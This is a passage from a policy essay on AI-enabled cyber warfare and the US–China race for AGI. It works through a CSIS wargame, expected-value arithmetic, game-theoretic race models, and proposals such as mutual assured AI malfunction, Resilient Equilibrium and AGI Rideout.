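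Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days while trains and aircraft kept running. In the second, it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies behind it. In the third, it targeted AI-enabled logistics tools that the Americans had left undefended, aiming to corrupt the data those tools ran on.

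CSIS concluded that China could use such attacks to gain time, a much more modest aim than a splendid cyber strike. The agent did not try to stop the United States from hacking back and did not need to, since a few days' delay might be enough while Washington decided what to do.

The rules made it nearly certain that the attacker would find a gap. Suppose, for illustration, that each side had 30 tokens and the lawmakers put three on each target. An agent that saw this could put six on each of five targets and win all five. If the lawmakers instead guarded some targets heavily, the agent could attack the others. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, and the side that moves second has a large advantage. The game illustrates how hard it is to defend everything, but it can't be used to estimate how many days a real port would be closed.

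It also cannot support CSIS's other claim, that the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Showing that would require comparing the agent's moves with what Chinese commanders actually do. CSIS could run a partial test by leaving some past operations out of the agent's training and checking whether it predicts them.

### What the missing probability is worth

RAND gives no probability for a cyber strike. How much that omission matters to a government depends on what it wants to buy.

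Suppose the strike would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the government uses, and has a 1 per cent probability. A resilience measure, such as keeping spare copies of hacking tools offline, costs 2 and would halve the loss. On average it saves 1 per cent of 500, which is 5, so it is worth buying. A crash programme to build the best AI before anyone else costs 50 and would remove the loss entirely. On average it saves 1 per cent of 1,000, which is 10, so it costs 40 more than it saves. If the probability is 10 per cent, the resilience measure saves 50 and the crash programme saves 100, so both are worth buying.

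The three senators who took Mitre's words to mean 0.5, 5 and 20 per cent would differ over the crash programme but agree about the resilience measure:

| Probability of the strike | Net gain from resilience (cost 2) | Net gain from the crash programme (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1% | 3 | −40 |
| 5% | 23 | 0 |
| 10% | 48 | 50 |
| 20% | 98 | 150 |

The resilience measure pays for itself at any probability above 0.4 per cent, while the crash programme does so only above 5 per cent. Once a government has the resilience measure, only half the loss is left to prevent, so the crash programme breaks even at 10 per cent. The missing probability therefore matters little in deciding whether to make cheap preparations, but a great deal in deciding whether to race.

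The probability of a strike still matters for cheap preparation, though. At one chance in 5,000, the resilience measure would save 0.1 and cost 2. Such measures are usually still worthwhile because they help with other problems. Offline copies and tested backups also protect against criminals, fires and faulty updates, and if these everyday benefits are worth more than 2, the measure is justified even if a cyber strike is impossible. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) has reported on a meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts looked for "no-regrets" actions of roughly this kind. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND essay (Jackson, 2026), likewise argues for making resilience and risk management core elements of national AI strategy.

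The calculation favours the crash programme because it assumes that the programme would work. A government could spend the 50 and still come second, and racing might also make a war more likely. On the other hand, a government may reasonably pay more than the average saving to avoid a disaster, as homeowners do when they buy insurance. If it treated the loss as three times as bad, the crash programme would break even at 1.7 per cent. People who want to race can therefore argue for either a higher probability or a larger loss, but they need evidence for whichever they choose.

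Sarma and colleagues' triggers suggest a middle course. A government could spend on resilience now and start the crash programme only if some observable event raised the probability from 1 to 10 per cent. This works if the warning comes early enough. If the programme takes three years and the trigger appears six months before the strike, the programme will finish too late. Mitre suggests that a wonder weapon might emerge suddenly, in which case the warning would be short.

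### When a rehearsal becomes an expectation

A serious objection to all this is that people who rehearse a contingency may come to expect it. The best evidence comes from RAND's own exercises in 1995. Molander and colleagues found no consensus among the players on how grave the threat of information warfare was, but the players "almost invariably" came to see the problem as more serious as the exercise went on. The researchers noticed the same change in themselves.

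They attributed it to learning, because the longer people worked on the subject, the more problems they found that nobody knew how to solve. That may well be right, and someone who has just discovered that no one is in charge of defending the telephone network should be more worried. But finding out that you are unprepared for an attack is not evidence that one is coming, and people can easily mistake one for the other. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely.

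RAND's exercises in the 1990s included scenarios of Iranian cyberattack, but Iranian hackers have not caused devastation in the thirty years since. Lawson notes that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. But Molander and colleagues also warned that information warfare has no front line and that American territory would no longer be safe. Chinese hackers have since borne this out by spending years inside American power and water systems. The exercises identified a weakness more accurately than they predicted who would exploit it.

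Some institutes blur the distinction between forecasts and planning contingencies. *Eroding Trust In Government* (2024), a CSIS report based on six tabletop exercises and a public survey, presents a combination of expert opinion and public attitudes as "the best prediction of an uncertain future". It also calls the cyber operations it studies "almost certain" to change the character of war, so it reads as a forecast rather than a planning exercise.

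The choice of date can have the same effect. CSIS's game for Congress takes place in 2027. But according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), American spy agencies had assessed earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. A near date makes a game feel urgent, and a lawmaker might remember the date but forget that the organisers chose it. CSIS also wants Congress to test draft bills against AI opponents, which could let the assumptions built into those opponents shape the law.

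Lawson thinks contingency plans are important and acknowledges that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic. RAND's variety of scenarios also helps. After playing through a Chinese moonshot, a rogue AI and an engineered virus, an official is less likely to leave convinced that any one scenario is coming than a member of Congress who has played only one game, about Taiwan.

On the figures above, if two hours of play raise an official's estimate of a cyber strike from 1 to 10 per cent, the crash programme goes from a loss of 40 to a gain of 50, although the official has learned nothing new about what AI can do. The resilience measure was already worth buying at 1 per cent. Organisers could measure the effect of play by asking players to estimate the probability of a strike before and after each session, and asking the same of a second group that only reads a briefing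 on the same facts.

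## What follows if leaders believe in a cyber first strike

A government that believes its rival is close to a disarming strike has a reason to act first, and that reason is just as strong if the strike is impossible. Mitre and Predd's fifth problem, the instability of the race for AGI, depends on this point. In his written testimony, Mitre warned that countries' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and of what the first to build it would gain, "could become as critical as the technology itself". Fearon's argument that a disarming nuclear strike would fail therefore helps prevent war only if leaders accept it.

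### How belief could start a war

Such beliefs have put forces on alert before. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike, and the KGB told its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government offices. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. NATO was not planning an attack and Moscow did not launch one, but historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

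Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the AI race can cause a war only if two things happen. National leaders must first acquire a motive for using force, such as fear or a sense of invincibility. Deterrence must then fail, so that they decide to attack despite the likely consequences. Mueller concentrates on that decision, whereas most writing on AI and war is about the motive. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, but thinks its date matters less than what leaders expect.

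The danger he takes most seriously is preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong. It might target data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them. For example, if state B thinks state A will be able to disable all of B's hackers next year, B might sabotage A's data centres now. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. If B thinks A will strike tonight, B might set off its implants while it still has them.

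China may have little interest in either. Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans build AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. Spying would then serve China better than sabotage, which could destroy the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller describes three approaches to averting a preventive attack. The first, "protect and preempt", is a form of denial. A state hides its AI facilities, hardens them, or spreads the work over so many sites that an attack would achieve little. It bears most of the burden in advance, whether or not anyone ever meant to attack, and the rival can still look for whatever it left unprotected. Denial also works badly against low-risk attacks, because an attacker may try even with a small chance of success. This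 is a bigger problem with hacking than with air raids. The "preempt" half means destroying the rival's means of attack first, which Mueller admits could set off a major war.

"Threaten and respond" relies on punishment, and costs less up front because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But the victim has to know who attacked it, and the attacker has to believe the threat. Threatening the attacker's AI projects may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen, as Mueller puts it. Belief in a splendid cyber strike makes it even harder to threaten punishment. If B's leaders think A can disable all of B's hackers, they can't threaten to hack back, and A may doubt that they would fire missiles in response to the loss of a data centre.

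A state that uses "reassure and reward" tries to make peace more attractive to its rival. It might share technology, open its projects to inspection, or even leave its own AI facilities exposed to attack as a sign of good faith. Mueller cites Japan as an example of what happens without reassurance. It went to war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions more than words.

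A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without undermining another, and thinks better ways of tracing covert attacks have no drawback. He expects deterrence to keep preventing most great-power wars, because the harm they would do is so obvious. He worries more about small attacks that the attacker hopes to deny responsibility for, since they can escalate.

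### Whether a long wait is worse

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the danger comes mainly from the period before AGI arrives. She starts from what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and its rival, unable to tell whether the weapons are for defence, arms too. Kreps argues that AI makes this worse because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in code, data and private computing clusters. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength. In her view, leaders have more chances to misjudge each other the longer AGI development stays hard to observe, so a faster and more visible race could be safer.

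She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides used similar simulations, they might at least agree on what would be dangerous.

Her Cold War evidence is hard to interpret. Crises between the superpowers became less frequent after 1962, and by then satellites were showing each side more of the other's forces. But both sides were also acquiring missiles that could survive a first strike. The decline in crises may have come from better information, secure retaliation, or both.

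Kreps's proposal also needs a moderate amount of openness, such as published test results and signs of how much computing power each project uses. This information would show roughly how good a rival's AI was, but not whether it had found a way into every enemy hacking team's computers, because the rival would have to keep that secret. Even openness about general progress is incomplete, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

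Miles Brundage attributes much of the danger to speed, because companies that are racing cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, think that uncertainty can restrain states. A government that doesn't know how large its lead is, or how long it will last, has less reason to gamble on it. This is compatible with Kreps's view, since the same uncertainty may frighten the state that is behind.

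Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Lifland and his fellow forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027. That would make the wait much shorter, but it would not necessarily make AI development more open.

### When accelerating is the best choice

Two mathematicians at RAND invented the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply it to two countries, each of which chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. They assume that exactly one country will build AGI, and use four quantities:

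- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first if its rival accelerates. It is less than a half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for example from misuse, loss of control or a clash between great powers.

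Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and costs it c, so accelerating is better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c anyway, so accelerating is better however large c is. When the condition holds, each country therefore does best to accelerate regardless of what the other does.

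With the invented values A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than 10. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by going carefully. If c were 20, a country that accelerated against a careful rival would get 56 instead of 66, so it would do better to go carefully too and get 60. Mutual caution would then be stable, but so would mutual acceleration, so each country would still need confidence that the other was going carefully.

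Suppose that A would be 80 and B would be 40 if nobody believed a cyber first strike was possible. Each percentage point of probability that leaders give it adds 1 to A, because the winner might disarm the loser, and takes 1 from B. The table above then describes leaders who think there is a 20 per cent chance that the strike is possible. With the same technology, careful development by both countries is stable if leaders put that chance below 5 per cent, and both race if they put it above 5 per cent.

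Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments hold the same beliefs, and suggest dropping this assumption in later work. The race may start even if only one government believes in the strike. A government that thinks the strike has no chance of working, but expects its rival to accelerate, gets a payoff of 50 by accelerating and 42 by holding back.

They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In the example, the net temptation to accelerate is 16 − 10, or 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as a careful country earns at least 0.67 more per round than one that accelerates. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 6 more. A distant AGI therefore makes caution easier to sustain, which weighs against Kreps's fear of a long wait. But this assumes that caution is more profitable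 until AGI arrives, and AI companies currently behave as if the opposite were true. The threat of accelerating permanently can also deter a rival, provided that each country can detect cheating.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the label itself. It allows for "deadlock", in which both sides prefer racing to pausing because they think the risk of disaster is very low. That can't happen in RAND's model, where mutual racing always leaves each country worse off by c. Leaders who saw almost no danger in racing would have no reason to want an agreement.

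*Nuclear fallacy*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, describes a grimmer situation. Both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each is tempted to launch an unfinished AGI because it is more afraid of the other side getting one. In RAND's terms, c is large but the gain from coming first is larger. This situation is possible but not inevitable, because a high enough c makes caution stable again.

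In Philip Root's 2026 models for RAND, the race already ends in mutual sabotage without wonder weapons, and adding them makes it worse. Repeated play and pre-emptive strikes make it worse still. The result for repeated play is surprising, since rivals who meet again can usually reward restraint and punish cheating. One possible explanation is that the victim of a disarming strike can't punish anyone afterwards. Cooperation becomes possible again when Root adds up the risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation over time. As these risks grow, both states may gain from working together to stop dangerous AI from spreading. This resembles raising c in the first model.

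### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter each other from racing to dominate AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting its training runs and, if necessary, by destroying its data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. The paper combines deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips from terrorists and to stay competitive.

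The proposal takes fear of a decisive lead seriously and gives the weaker state a response short of nuclear war. States have sometimes acted this way, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Iraq could do little in return. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr has since restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to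 justify a war. They add that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone noticed could block the attack meant to stop it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. If 5 of every 100 rival projects were dangerous, and spies correctly classified 90 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, they would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, about two thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects. Better spying would reduce the errors, but each state has a strong reason to hide the information its rival needs.

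Hacking is the cheapest and least provocative form of sabotage, so a state that could disable its rival's hackers with a disarming cyber strike would also leave the rival few options short of bombing. MAIM would then be weakest against the weapon that people most want it to prevent.

The critics' objection about credibility is weaker for small acts of sabotage. A state doesn't need to destroy every data centre to delay a training run by a few months, and Stuxnet shows that governments will carry out such sabotage secretly. But delay alone may not deter a country that thinks AGI is worth waiting for.

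### Restraint and resilience

Under Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, they would make their societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents, with stronger infrastructure, dispersed data centres and plans for running essential services in a crisis. Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, because peace then depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on each side being ready to attack first.

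The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so no single step would let one country disarm the other. The public record so far supports this assumption, since the length of tasks that AI can handle has grown quickly but without an overnight jump. Steady but very rapid progress could still look sudden to a government that takes a year to respond.

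Mazarr also claims that neither side currently fears a sudden defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead, and Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. But RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* reports that national security circles see a sprint to a clear finish line that they expect someone to reach within a few years. American officials may believe in this sprint but feel confident of winning it. If so, news that China had taken the lead might alarm them, because believers in a first-mover advantage wanted the more aggressive response in the Two Moonshots exercise that Predd and colleagues ran.

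A promise not to attack is also hard to rely on, because a state can break it quickly. The other side may see continued investment as racing. Mazarr admits that promises alone would achieve little and hopes that resilience will make them less necessary.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller go further in accepting that the United States might not come first. During the Cold War, a force that could "ride out" an attack could absorb it and still retaliate, so its commanders didn't have to fire on the first warning. In the AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would prepare similarly for a rival's AI by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, without trying to slow AI down or relying on a US victory.

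American preparations against a cyber strike could reduce the incentive to race. In the numerical example, suppose these preparations mean that a Chinese cyber strike would no longer be disarming, which raises the US payoff for coming second from 20 to 55 and lowers China's payoff for coming first from 100 to 65. Each country's gap between first and second place then falls from 80 to 45. The gain from accelerating becomes 0.2 × 45, or 9, which is less than the cost of 10, so mutual caution becomes stable. The preparations change both countries' incentives without a treaty or any need to see inside each other's laboratories. Jackson's essay for RAND makes a related argument that resilience could help countries that lose the sprint do better later.

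The strategy's weak point is that countries may not be able to prepare for weapons nobody has invented. A country can keep offline copies of its hacking tools whatever the threat, but it can't buy a defence against an unknown flaw. A lead in AI may also compound, as it does in some of Sytsma's simulations, so a country that survives its first year behind a rival may be in worse trouble by the fifth. Frelinger and Mueller propose continuing to develop countermeasures, but that takes good AI, so the strategy works only if the United States doesn't fall very far behind.

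Some preparations could also frighten a rival. Mueller thinks most measures to protect AI facilities threaten nobody, and this is true of spare data centres and backup power. But if A made its important networks impossible to hack, B's hackers could no longer retaliate against them, and B might reasonably wonder whether A was preparing to strike. Spare hacking tools and dispersed teams are more reassuring, because they let A retaliate after an attack without stopping B from doing the same.

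### Whether the warning feeds the belief

If the belief is dangerous even when it is false, RAND may be adding to the danger by publishing the idea of a splendid cyber strike. Mueller advises the country leading the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war if its rival is insecure. His advice is for the US government, though he notes that companies seeking investment make such claims much more loudly and have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The advice also applies to Mitre, a RAND vice president, since a foreign official could easily take what he told the Senate as a sign of American thinking.

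In RAND's own research, a possibility raised by Mitre and Predd has become a premise in a calculation of why countries race. Abraham and colleagues cite them when they write that the first country to reach AGI could plausibly gain a military advantage. This use is justified, because Abraham and colleagues' model asks what follows if governments believe the claim.

Warning about a wonder weapon is also different from seeking one. In his spoken testimony, Mitre asked the government to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead, which should alarm nobody. He also asked it to look for pathways to a wonder weapon of its own. A Chinese planner who read that could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted one.

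The usual reply is that officials will encounter the idea even if RAND does not publish it. They can find it in Aschenbrenner's essays, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and in the claims of AI companies, and many people in national security circles already see AGI as a sprint. RAND's silence would leave the discussion to people less inclined to hedge. Publication also allows criticism. Fearon, for example, quotes Mitre and Predd's sentence about decisive wonder weapons and argues that, if he is right, governments have less reason to take costly or extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first.

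This is a good reason to publish, but RAND's authority may still add something. In the example above, leaders who move from 4 to 6 per cent switch from caution to racing, so even a small push could matter. How the idea is presented therefore matters too. Mitre's testimony contains no argument against the cyber strike. Six months later, the collection he helped edit included Fearon's chapter, but a senator who had heard the testimony would have had to go looking for it.
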